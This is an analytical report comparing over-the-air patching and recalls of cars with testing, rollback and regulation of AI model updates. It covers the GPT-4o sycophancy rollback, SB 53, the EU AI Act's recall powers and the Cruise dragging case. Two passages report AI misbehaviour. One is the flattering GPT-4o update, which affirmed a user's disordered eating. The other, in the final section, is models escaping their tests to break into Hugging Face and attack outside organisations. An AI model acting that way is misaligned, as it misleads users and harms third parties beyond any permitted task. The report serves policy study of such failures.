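NHTSA opened an audit query the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), says the agency will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, and how far Tesla relied on its judgment that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

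Many federal standards are written for cars with human drivers. If a rule describes how a brake pedal should work, Tesla could argue that the rule doesn't apply to a car without one, while NHTSA could argue that the car needs a pedal. Under self-certification, the manufacturer decides first whether the rule applies. The query doesn't show that the Cybercab is dangerous or breaks any rule, and NHTSA appears not to have announced a result by early December. But the cars were already in service when the agency began to examine Tesla's reasoning.

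### Which changes to a model need new tests

Developers often decide for themselves which changes to a model need fresh evaluation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The risk assessments they must summarise concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so the painkiller error would fall outside them.

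The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers that sign its safety chapter to update their risk assessment when they have reason to think a change has materially undermined it. The code's examples include further training, access to more tools, and a change in how people use the model. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change in the EU. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

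Developers' own frameworks have mostly used capability to decide which updates to assess. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements from further training. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered new frontier models, incremental updates that turned out to be much more capable, and new features that made an earlier safety report outdated.

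In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI added reviews at each stage of a model's progress, with one before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The first review catches some dangers earlier than a check at release would, because a model can do harm inside the company. But changing the prompt of a model that is already public doesn't move it to a new stage, so it wouldn't trigger one of these reviews.

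| Rule | Edited system prompt | New tool | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably no new report | Unclear | New report if the developer considers the change substantial |
| EU code | New assessment only if the effect on risk is material | New assessment if material | New assessment if material |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Unlikely to need review | Review if the old safety report no longer fits | Review if the model is new or much more capable |
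| OpenAI's 2026 stages | No new stage | No new stage | Review before staff use and before release of a new model |

A rule that requires checks only when an update makes a model more capable is poorly suited to catching many ordinary faults. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users didn't make it much more capable. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, which the company blamed on a change to Grok's instructions that had been live for 16 hours. Such a rule would probably have missed both faults.

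The amount of computing power used is not a much better guide to which updates need checking. Under European Commission guidelines, a business that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Yet the training on insecure code that made GPT-4o give harmful answers used far less.

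A more useful question, from Regulation 156, is whether the old test results still cover the changed product. The painkiller example shows how this question would apply to a model.

Suppose a developer edits the system prompt to keep answers short, and the model stops reminding parents to check the bottle. The error rate stays at one in 20,000, but the share of parents who follow a wrong dose without checking it might rise from one in ten to one in five. That would double the number of children who need hospital treatment, from about seven a year to about 15. The old tests no longer cover the product, even though the weights have not changed.

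Developers edit prompts too often to run a full evaluation each time. They could run a fixed set of safety questions automatically and compare the answers with those from the previous prompt. At one cent per answer, 300,000 questions would cost $3,000. Counting only wrong doses would miss this change, so the test should also check whether the reminder is still there.

Now suppose the developer connects the model to an app that sends parents medicine reminders, and the model enters the dose without a parent checking it. All 20 triple doses a day would reach a child, and the hospital cases would rise to about 73 a year. Tests of the model's written advice wouldn't cover this use. The developer should test the whole system again whenever a tool lets the model do something it could previously only describe, or removes a step where a person might have caught a mistake.

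If another company runs the tool, the developer should repeat the tests whenever it learns of a significant change, and run a smaller set on a schedule in case it isn't told about one.

After further training changes a model's weights, the developer should assume that none of the old test results still apply. It can repeat the old tests and add questions about whatever the training was meant to change.

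For all three kinds of change, the developer should compare the new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that had a full evaluation. Suppose the limit is a 10% increase in errors, and each of 20 successive updates raises the error rate by 5%. Every update would pass when compared only with its predecessor, but the final error rate would be about 2.7 times the original.

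### Should a regulator approve models first?

None of these AI rules requires a regulator's permission before release. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the US Food and Drug Administration as the best-known regulator with such a requirement. The agency makes companies test a new drug and can then refuse to let them sell it. The paper argues that this system would suit frontier models poorly, though it doesn't claim that approval could never work.

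The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a specific molecule, so results from thousands of patients all concern the same thing. A model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to software that lets it act as an agent. It is then unclear whether the regulator must approve it as a new product, and whether evidence about the old version still counts.

Carmakers, like AI developers, now update their products after release, and Regulation 156 partly addresses how to check those updates. The authority approves a starting version and the carmaker's procedure for assessing changes, so it doesn't need to treat each update as a new car. This works less well for AI models. A carmaker can usually list the systems that a steering update might affect, but a developer that retrains a model can't list every behaviour that might change. A regulator could still approve the developer's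 procedure, but it would have to require broad tests after retraining.

Carpenter and Ezell also point out that drug regulators know which harms to look for. Regulators have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate how likely it is. But people who test AI models may not have imagined the most dangerous failures. The paper compares them with banks before the 2008 financial crisis, whose stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

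This is a good argument against relying on approval alone, but a weaker one against requiring approval for dangers that testers already know how to measure, such as help with hacking or making weapons. RDW didn't assume its tests had found everything either, since it asked Tesla for monthly reports after the approval. But follow-up duties need enforcement. Drug companies had promised 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them five years later, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

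A regulator also needs to know what the developer has done. Drug trials involve hospitals, doctors and public funding bodies, so they are hard to hide. But a developer can train and test a model inside its own data centre, and a business that later builds on the model may lack the information to test it properly. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the enormous computing power needed for training could help regulators detect new models. Regulators couldn't detect an edited prompt or a new tool this way, because these changes need hardly any computing power.

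The most obvious practical objection to checking updates before release is that it takes too long. RDW spent 18 months checking FSD, and most frontier models are their developer's best for less time than that. Delay also causes harm when the update fixes a safety problem. If a regulator took 90 days to approve a patch for the painkiller error, the model would recommend about 1,800 more triple doses, and about two more children would need hospital treatment.

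Requiring approval doesn't have to mean a long review of every update. RDW's long review was for a new kind of product, and RDW handled the November changes under the existing approval. An AI regulator could review an urgent patch after its release, provided the patch only restricts what the model does. A bad filter released this way could still block thousands of correct answers, but the developer could remove it within hours.

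Supporters of approval can also cite Carpenter and Ezell's account of how it affects testing. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would require on its own, so the company tests more before applying. The company also has a reason to be honest about the current product, because it will need the same regulator's permission for the next one. Recalls give a developer less reason to test early, because they happen only if somebody finds a fault.

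Requiring a regulator's approval before release is most justified where a later repair can't undo the harm. Examples are publishing the weights of a model that might help people make weapons, and giving an agent control over equipment or money where one mistake could be disastrous. In those cases, a second opinion is worth a delay of a few months. Requiring approval for every change to a hosted chatbot would cause much more delay and prevent much less harm. A developer with an audited procedure could make most of those decisions itself, as carmakers do under Regulation 156, as long as the regulator can inspect its records and withdraw that freedom if the developer abuses it.

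## Releasing early and patching later

Critics of Tesla and of AI developers often complain that a company that can cheaply fix a product after selling it has less reason to test it first. The economics is less clear-cut than this suggests, partly because customers also gain from getting a product sooner.

### Why a large market favours early release

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a company that can release software with bugs and pay to fix them afterwards. This cost is fixed because writing a patch takes the same work for a thousand customers as for ten million, and sending out another copy costs almost nothing. They found that a larger market therefore gives the company an incentive to release a buggier product earlier.

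Some invented figures show why. Suppose a company could remove a fault by delaying release for a month, which would cost it $2 in profit per customer. If it releases now, refunds and lost goodwill will cost it $1 per customer. Repairing the fault will cost another $1 million in total for software, or $5 per unit for a physical product.

| Customers | Cost of waiting | Cost of releasing software now | Cost of releasing a physical product now |
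|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.2 million | $1.1 million | $0.6 million |
| 10 million | $20 million | $11 million | $60 million |

The software company should wait in the small market and release now in the large one. The maker of the physical product should wait in both, because all its costs grow in proportion to the number of customers. Arora and colleagues likewise found that market size has no effect on the quality of physical goods.

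In the model in *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases its software later than would be best for society, and with fewer bugs. This is plausibly because it can't charge customers the full value of having the product sooner, so it has too little reason to hurry. An earlier version of the paper, from 2003, adds a competitor. In that version, the company with the more valuable product always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but it also spends more on patching. AI developers compete hard, so this version fits them better, though an earlier release could still be good for customers if a monopolist waits too long.

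A hosted model is closer to the hosted software in *Patching the Cloud*, which compares programs run by the vendor with programs run by customers. The vendor of a hosted program profits most by releasing it earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them, even though it bears more of the cost of defects. It may still remove more defects than would be efficient for society.

These results are reassuring for a spreadsheet program, whose bugs mostly waste its own users' time and money. Users can decide whether having it early is worth the trouble, and pay less if it isn't. That reasoning fails when a fault injures somebody who isn't a customer. A child getting off a school bus gains nothing from an early robotaxi release and can't ask for a lower price. In the table, releasing the software now saves the company $9 million in the large market. If the fault also did bystanders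 $15 million of harm that the company never had to pay for, society could easily be worse off.

The reasoning also requires customers to know roughly how faulty the product is. A parent asking a model about a painkiller can't account for a one-in-20,000 error they have never heard of.

### How long people are exposed to a fault

Whether early release does more harm than good depends on how often the product fails and how long the fault lasts. A simple formula combines them:

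expected harm = failure rate × uses per day × harm per failure × (days to detect + days to fix + days to roll out)

An over-the-air update shortens only the time it takes to deliver a fix. It doesn't help anyone notice the fault or work out how to correct it. Data from connected cars could speed up detection, but that is a separate technology, and someone has to examine the data.

Waymo finished updating its cars 56 days after the first event it traced to its school bus fault. It spent the first 38 days noticing the problem, finding the cause, developing a hotfix and getting a committee to approve it. The rollout began six days later and took 12 days. Even if Waymo could have updated every car instantly, the fault would have lasted 44 days. Some cars had been running the faulty software since 20 August, so the exposure may have lasted up to 89 days.

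Suppose Waymo's cars met 500 stopped school buses a day and wrongly passed one in 1,000. They would have wrongly passed 28 in 56 days. The model with the painkiller error fails only once in 20,000 answers, but it answers 400,000 questions a day about children's doses. In the same period, it would recommend a triple dose 1,120 times. To keep the total down to 28, its developer would have to detect the error, fix it and install the fix everywhere within about 34 hours.

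The next table changes one part of the painkiller case at a time. It assumes that the model keeps failing at the full rate until the rollout ends, which slightly overstates the totals.

| Case | Days exposed | Triple doses recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's timings | 56 | 1,120 |
| Rollout takes 180 days, as it might with workshop visits | 224 | 4,480 |
| Rollout is instant | 44 | 880 |
| Detection and development take 8 days instead of 38 | 26 | 520 |
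| Better testing halves the error rate before release | 56 | 560 |

Wireless delivery cuts total harm by three-quarters compared with workshop visits. The developer could waste that benefit by testing less carefully, though the error rate at release could be four times as high before people were worse off than they had been with careful testing and slow repairs. Once delivery takes only a few days, speeding it up further does little good, and the developer can prevent more harm by testing better or noticing faults sooner.

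### Harm that continues after the patch

The formula assumes that harm stops when the fix arrives. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't start properly to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines were still cancelling flights days later.

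A patch can't undo what a model has already done either. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's only copy of a database, or publishes private medical records, once in 100,000 runs, and people run it 10,000 times a day. The chance of at least one such event on the first day is 9.5%. A developer that always patches within a day still takes that risk with every release that has such a fault. If one such event would be a disaster, the only safe approach is to find the fault before release.

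The rollout of an open-weight model may never end. If it doesn't, the exposure has no limit, and multiplying the failure rate by a number of days is no longer useful.

### Has wireless updating made car software worse?

Carmakers save money by repairing cars remotely. General Motors spent $4.1 billion on recalls in 2015, according to KSL's *High-tech cars take the pain out of recalls, but there's a catch*. The software company Perforce cites an estimate by Harman, which sells software for wireless updates, that such updates cut the cost of a software recall from $500 to $66.50 per vehicle. At those rates, the cost of recalling 400,000 cars would fall from $200 million to about $27 million. A software fault is therefore a smaller financial risk for a carmaker that can fix it remotely.

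It is much harder to show that carmakers responded by testing less. In 2025, software recalls were approaching a record for the sixth year in a row, according to Envorso's *Auto Software Recalls Approach Record For 6th Straight Year*. But new cars contain more software, so more recalls would be likely even if code quality stayed the same. A carmaker may also be more willing to declare a recall when the repair is cheap, which would increase recalls while making drivers safer.

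AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, by an adviser to Envorso, counts 232 software recalls in the United States in 2025. Only 42 (18%) offered a wireless repair, up from 13% in 2023. Carmakers were therefore releasing plenty of faulty software even when they had to pay dealers to correct it, which suggests that cheap patching isn't the main cause. The adviser thinks the convenience of wireless updates may have encouraged some companies to rush, and cites a Ford Mach-E update that caused a loss of power brake assist. That example shows that a wireless update can be dangerous, but not that Ford would have tested the update more if the cars had needed to visit a dealer.

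Yoav Levy, whose company Upstream sells software for detecting vehicle faults, says carmakers have shortened their development and validation cycles (Leggett, 2025, *Recalls*). He mainly blames competition from new electric car makers, particularly in China. He offers no measurements of testing time, and his company benefits if carmakers worry about undetected faults.

The evidence that updates cause short-term disruption is better. El Asad, Köhler and colleagues (2026) studied a factory where about 98.6% of cars normally passed through final assembly without a fault in *Quantifying the Impact of Software Updates through First Time Quality*. After major software releases, that share fell by 7 to 11 percentage points and took one to three weeks to recover. The researchers attributed 3 to 4 points of the fall to errors caused by the updates. However, these cars were still in the factory, so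 the study doesn't show how many faults reached drivers.

No published study appears to isolate the effect of wireless updates on defect rates or testing time. Research on the causes of recalls is thin. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, which studies factories rather than software, calls evidence on their operational causes "almost nonexistent". A useful study would follow the same carmakers before and after they introduced wireless updates, and compare the hours spent testing each release with the faults found per mile driven. The carmakers have the testing figures, and a regulator could ask for them.

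Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence that bugs become more expensive to fix the longer they stay in the code. Software engineers have traditionally used that claim to argue for testing early. If it were true, companies would have a financial reason to test early even when patches are cheap to deliver. However, they measured only the effort developers needed to resolve each problem. A bug that is fixed late can do users a great deal of harm, even if fixing it takes no more effort than it would have earlier.

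### Tesla's public beta

Tesla went further than most carmakers in letting customers try unfinished software. In October 2020, it gave a small group of owners a "beta" version of FSD that could drive on city streets under their supervision. It later let other owners apply, and admitted those with high scores for careful driving first. By the end of 2022, any owner in North America who had paid for FSD could use the beta.

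The gradual expansion limited the number of cars affected by early mistakes. The emergency braking fault that led to a recall in October 2021 came from a beta release that Tesla began withdrawing within about a day. But the careful drivers who went first were probably quicker to correct FSD's mistakes than later users would be, so a low crash rate among them would have been weak evidence that the software was ready for everyone.

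In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving beta let them roll slowly through some stop signs. Tesla had designed this behaviour, so testing would not have revealed it as a bug. Before release, the company needed somebody to tell it that the design was unacceptable.

The February 2023 recall covered every car with the beta. These cars could drive straight from a lane reserved for turning, enter an intersection on a yellow light without enough caution, or respond too slowly to a change in the speed limit. NHTSA had raised the problems with Tesla in January. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but filed the recall anyway, and stopped giving the beta to new drivers until it had a fix. Tesla knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related and no injuries.

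Although some faults appear only after millions of miles on public roads, a test team can stage a turning lane and a yellow light in an afternoon. A company such as Tesla should check how its software handles these situations before giving it to hundreds of thousands of drivers. Tesla's drivers had at least agreed to supervise an unfinished system, but other people on the road had not. In 2025, China told carmakers to stop this kind of public trial.

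### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented AI case is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company tested the update and why it released it.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal rewarded agreement. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

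| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for excessive flattery | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI released the model because its scores were good, even though a few experienced testers were uneasy about it. The company later called this "the wrong call". Its published rules for the model discouraged flattery, and its staff had discussed the risk of it for some time, but the release tests did not check for flattery.

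OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, less than a tenth of the time Waymo needed.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Some of the answers could have done harm. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts how a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger and got them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". A rollback would not have helped a real patient who had already acted on that answer. If OpenAI had limited the new version to 1% of users until the following week, it would have reached about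 5 million people.

OpenAI doesn't say whether being able to roll back quickly influenced its decision, so the case doesn't prove that easy patching made the company careless. Releasing because of good scores would have been a mistake even if a rollback had been impossible. Still, a company that expected any mistake to last a year would probably have taken its testers' doubts more seriously.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce known limitations with each update. These changes are sensible, but they are voluntary, so the company could drop them.

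### Releases and delays in 2026

Developers still release changes they soon have to undo. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, August 2026) describes companies withdrawing AI features within days of launch, which suggests that some were using the launch as a test. However, failures attract attention, and a list of them doesn't show how many other features worked.

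Some faults last for weeks even when the developer controls every copy. For about six weeks in spring 2026, users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful and less capable. According to mcp.directory's *Why Claude felt dumber in early 2026*, Anthropic eventually identified three causes, in the system prompt, the settings for how hard the model reasons, and the storage of earlier context. The weights hadn't changed. Anthropic could correct all three faults centrally, but establishing that the complaints were right and finding out why took longer.

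Training for one purpose can also make a model worse at another. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reports complaints that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had promoted for technical work, had a flatter tone and was worse at translation. Neither these complaints nor the Claude Code episode was mainly about safety, but a developer that misses a decline in translation might also miss one in medical advice.

In September 2026, however, OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI could have released the model and corrected it later, as it had with GPT-4o. At least one leading developer will therefore sometimes accept a delay, even when it has strong competitors.

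### What users find and testers miss

Developers have a good argument for releasing a product before they have found every fault. Some errors depend on a combination of settings, files and habits that no test team would think to try. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, note that testers often can't reproduce an error that a customer has found, even with the same input. At the time, Mozilla was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day from its users.

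Their model of the process is simple:

bugs found per day = detection rate × bugs not yet found

Before release, how fast bugs are found depends on the company's testers. Afterwards, it depends on the number of users, the share who send reports, and how likely each of them is to hit a given bug. Suppose one user is a hundred-thousandth as likely as the whole test team to find a particular bug in a week. Ten million users who send reports would still find it about 100 times as fast. If the company then fixes the bug quickly, later users get a better product than months of private testing could have given them.

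August and Niculescu found that a company should sometimes release later when users report more errors. Early users suffer from the bugs they discover, and they may stop trusting the company or warn others against its product.

Users also have to recognise a fault before they can report it. A crash is obvious, but a parent may not notice when a model confidently states the wrong dose of a medicine. Flattery is even harder to catch through user reports because some users liked it. Their ratings helped cause the fault in GPT-4o and then made the new version look good in the trial. One pharmacist or suspicious tester may find more faults like these than ten million users.

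Gradual release limits the damage from faults that nobody found in advance. It works well for common faults. If the GPT-4o trial had included a measure of flattery, OpenAI could probably have stopped the update at that stage.

Staged releases often miss rare faults. If 1% of parents received the model with the painkiller error, it would answer 4,000 of their questions a day and recommend a triple dose about once every five days. It would have a 25% chance of making no such error in a week, and if it made one or two, the parents might not notice. Waymo also released its faulty software in stages, but the first event it traced to the fault came only after the software was in wide use. A developer should therefore make each stage long enough to catch the rarest fault it needs to catch. If that stage would have to last months, the developer should look for the fault with a large test instead.

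### Giving developers a reason to test

When every repair needed a workshop visit, the cost of repairs discouraged carmakers from releasing faulty cars. Developers of hosted models have never faced such a cost. Regulators could create another deterrent in several ways, but some of them would lead developers to hide faults.

A fixed fine for each recall is the worst option, because a developer can avoid it by not declaring the defect. NHTSA can fine carmakers for reporting a defect late, which encourages them to report defects promptly. A regulator could also penalise a developer for skipping a test it had promised to run, or for ignoring a failed test. That would deter the most careless releases, but it would not have applied to the GPT-4o update, which passed the tests OpenAI had.

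The fine could instead rise with the number of dangerous failures before the patch. In the painkiller example, a developer would pay much less for 28 triple doses than for 1,120, so it would gain from testing better, detecting the fault sooner or fixing it faster. But the regulator would have to rely on the developer's own count. A developer that looked carefully for failures would pay more than one that didn't, unless outsiders could search a sample of the conversations.

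Liability lets injured people claim compensation from the developer. It can cover harm to bystanders, which the product's price does not cover and the early-release model leaves out. Musser (2025) notes that the CrowdStrike outage came amid renewed interest in a federal law that would make software developers liable for harm from flawed code.

August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, compared vendor liability with other policies for security flaws and found that making vendors pay for users' losses doesn't improve social welfare in the short run. That result may not apply to hosted models, because software customers have to install many security patches themselves, while the developer of a hosted model can install a fix for most customers. A greater problem with liability for AI is that victims may not know what caused their injury. A parent can't sue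 over a triple dose without learning that the model was making that error. Liability would work much better if the developer had to disclose the defect publicly.

Disclosure deadlines can speed up repairs. Arora, Telang and Hao (2008) found that vendors typically release security patches more slowly than would be best for society. A public body can pressure them by setting a date after which it will publish the flaw. This shortens the time people are exposed, but it doesn't encourage anyone to test before release, and a very short deadline could lead to a rushed patch.

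A rule requiring staged release would apply before the harm happens. The developer would have to state in advance what it will measure at each stage and which results will stop the rollout. It would also have to record any objections from its own testers and explain why it went ahead despite them. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why it released the new GPT-4o when some testers thought it felt off. Urgent safety patches would again need a faster process.

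Repeat recalls are a sign that a company isn't testing its fixes enough before releasing them. AutoSoftToday found that 13.4% of the software recalls in 2025 involved another attempt at an earlier repair. Volvo had repaired nearly 93% of 413,151 cars with faulty rear cameras when it had to replace the remedy and start over. Ford tried three times to deal with leaking fuel injectors through software alone before it added new parts. Software was the cheaper repair, which may be why Ford kept trying it.

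Increasing the checks after each recall would be safer than setting a strict limit on recalls, because a company that had reached the limit would still have to fix the next fault. After a second recall for the same dangerous behaviour, the developer could be required to have an outside tester confirm that the next remedy works before calling the defect fixed. The developer could still send an urgent patch straight away, but would have to keep the affected feature off or restricted until the tester had finished. Losing the feature for a few weeks would cost the developer far more than sending another patch, so it would have a strong reason to get the first one right.

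## Powers to restrict, correct or withdraw a deployed model

A rule that keeps a dangerous feature switched off works only if somebody can enforce it. NHTSA can order a recall, demand records and fine a carmaker, although it can't order private owners to stop driving their cars. The European Commission has had broadly similar powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2026. American states' powers are mostly limited to requiring developers to disclose information and fining them if they don't.

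### When a carmaker refuses

Under section 30118 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, once NHTSA makes a final decision that a vehicle has a safety defect, it "shall order" the maker to notify owners and provide a remedy. NHTSA never made that decision in the Smart Summon case, so it could close the case without a recall.

A maker can fight the order in court for years. The U.S. Code meanwhile lets NHTSA require a provisional notice telling owners how to reduce the risk and that the free repair depends on the outcome of the case.

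Section 30166 of the U.S. Code gives NHTSA the power to investigate. Its staff may enter a factory, copy records, inspect a crashed vehicle and impound it for up to 72 hours. They can also demand answers under oath and subpoena witnesses, and a court can punish a refusal as contempt.

The fines are a weaker threat than they appear because the total is capped. A maker that fails to carry out a recall faces a maximum fine of $27,874 per vehicle, the same amount that applies per day to a late crash report. Under eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*, the overall cap is about $139 million in both cases, and a maker reaches it with about 5,000 vehicles. For a recall of two million cars, the cap works out to about $70 per car, which is less than many workshop repairs cost. The recall order is a stronger threat because a court can enforce it.

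A maker that is willing to act may have no fix yet, or owners may be slow to install one. The maker can then advise owners not to drive the affected cars, and NHTSA can publicise the advice. NHTSA's *Ford, Mazda Issue “Do Not Drive” Warnings for More Than 457,000 Vehicles* describes how the two companies did this for cars with old Takata airbags.

Even an over-the-air update can leave some people at risk if they don't install it. In June 2025, Volvo recalled 11,469 hybrid and electric cars that could lose their brakes after coasting downhill for at least 100 seconds in certain driving modes. Volvo had introduced the fault with an earlier recall repair for rear cameras. The new fix was available wirelessly, but about 1,000 cars didn't have it by 15 July, so NHTSA urged their owners to install it and to avoid those driving modes until they had. The developer of a hosted model could switch off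 a faulty feature for all users without waiting for them to install an update.

### Cruise in 2023

Cruise was a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which pulling over would normally be sensible.

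| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | Cruise meets regulators. It gives NHTSA the full video but files a written report that omits the dragging |
| 11 October | Cruise's ten-day report omits the dragging too |
| 13 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) receives the full video |
| 16 October | NHTSA opens an investigation into how Cruise's cars behave around pedestrians |
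| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| 26 October | Cruise pauses its whole driverless fleet |
| 3 November | Cruise describes the dragging in an updated report to NHTSA |
| 7 November | Cruise files a recall of 950 driving systems |
| September 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay NHTSA $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | Cruise agrees to pay a $500,000 criminal fine |
| January 2025 | NHTSA closes its investigation |

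California acted faster than NHTSA could have forced a recall. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) wrote that Cruise had shown it footage ending at the car's first stop, and that it learned from another agency that the car had then dragged a pedestrian. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 11 days after receiving the rest of the video. Cruise could demand a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force while the company waited.

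The California DMV could suspend Cruise's permits quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. NHTSA has to show that a defect exists before it can order a recall, whereas Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems before it could get its permits back. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension but allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver.

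That exception let Cruise collect evidence about its software fix while a person was ready to take over. Cruise installed the fix in the supervised cars, which stayed on the road, and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service.

The penalties for incomplete reporting came much later. NHTSA asserted in its *Consent Order* of September 2024 that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both of its first reports. At today's maximum daily rate, the penalty for leaving one report incomplete for 31 days and the other for 23 would be about $1.5 million, roughly what Cruise paid. NHTSA didn't explain how it reached the sum.

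The criminal case concerned the same omission. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024), Cruise's staff tried to play the full recording for NHTSA on a video call the morning after the crash, but technical problems prevented the agency from seeing the dragging. The staff sent NHTSA the full video that day but didn't correct the written report. Cruise admitted providing a false record with the intent to influence the investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if the company cooperated and set up a safety compliance programme.

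The two fines came to $2 million. Losing its driverless service must have hurt Cruise far more, since General Motors had spent over $10 billion on the company before ending its robotaxi funding in December 2024. NHTSA closed its investigation the next month, partly because Cruise's software was no longer in use on public roads. As a result, nobody found out whether the remedy would have worked in ordinary driverless service.

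The consent order also shows what a regulator can demand of a company it no longer trusts. For two years, Cruise had to report every 90 days on its mileage in each zip code, its traffic violations and every significant software update. It also had to say which safety results would make it reduce its operations. A regulator could reasonably impose similar terms on an AI developer that had hidden a serious fault, including a requirement to report its changes to prompts and filters.

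### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act defines recall and withdrawal separately. A recall is meant to get an AI system back from the people using it, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal is meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. An American vehicle recall differs from both because it usually ends in a repair.

The EU AI Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots. Article 93 applies both terms to general-purpose models without redefining them. For a hosted model, the two are nearly the same, since shutting down the service stops both existing and new customers from using it. For an open-weight model, a withdrawal could stop official downloads, but a recall would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

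According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three kinds of measure:

- steps to meet the provider's basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

Despite the word "request", a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A developer with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several times NHTSA's maximum.

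The Commission can also demand documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, may first talk to the provider. If the provider makes commitments in those talks, the Commission can make them legally binding. Similarly, NHTSA usually secures recalls without ordering them.

The EU amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's enforcement powers over models began. The amendment postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It did not roll back anything already in force, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

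The AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). This change matters particularly for patches, because a single authority can examine a developer's model together with the prompts and filters in its own app. A business that builds an app on another company's model may still answer to a national authority.

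Article 93 would be hard to apply to the painkiller error. Seven hospital cases a year are serious for the families, but they probably aren't a systemic risk, which involves harm on a large scale. The third power doesn't explicitly require a systemic risk, but the Commission may use it only where "necessary and appropriate", and withdrawing a whole model over one kind of wrong answer would be hard to justify. The AI Act's powers over models suit much larger dangers, whereas NHTSA can order a recall for a fault that affects a few dozen cars.

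### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first use of these powers may involve models that escaped from their developers' tests. In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or be delayed until January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Among other things, it wanted to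 know whether the agents had attacked any organisations based in the EU.

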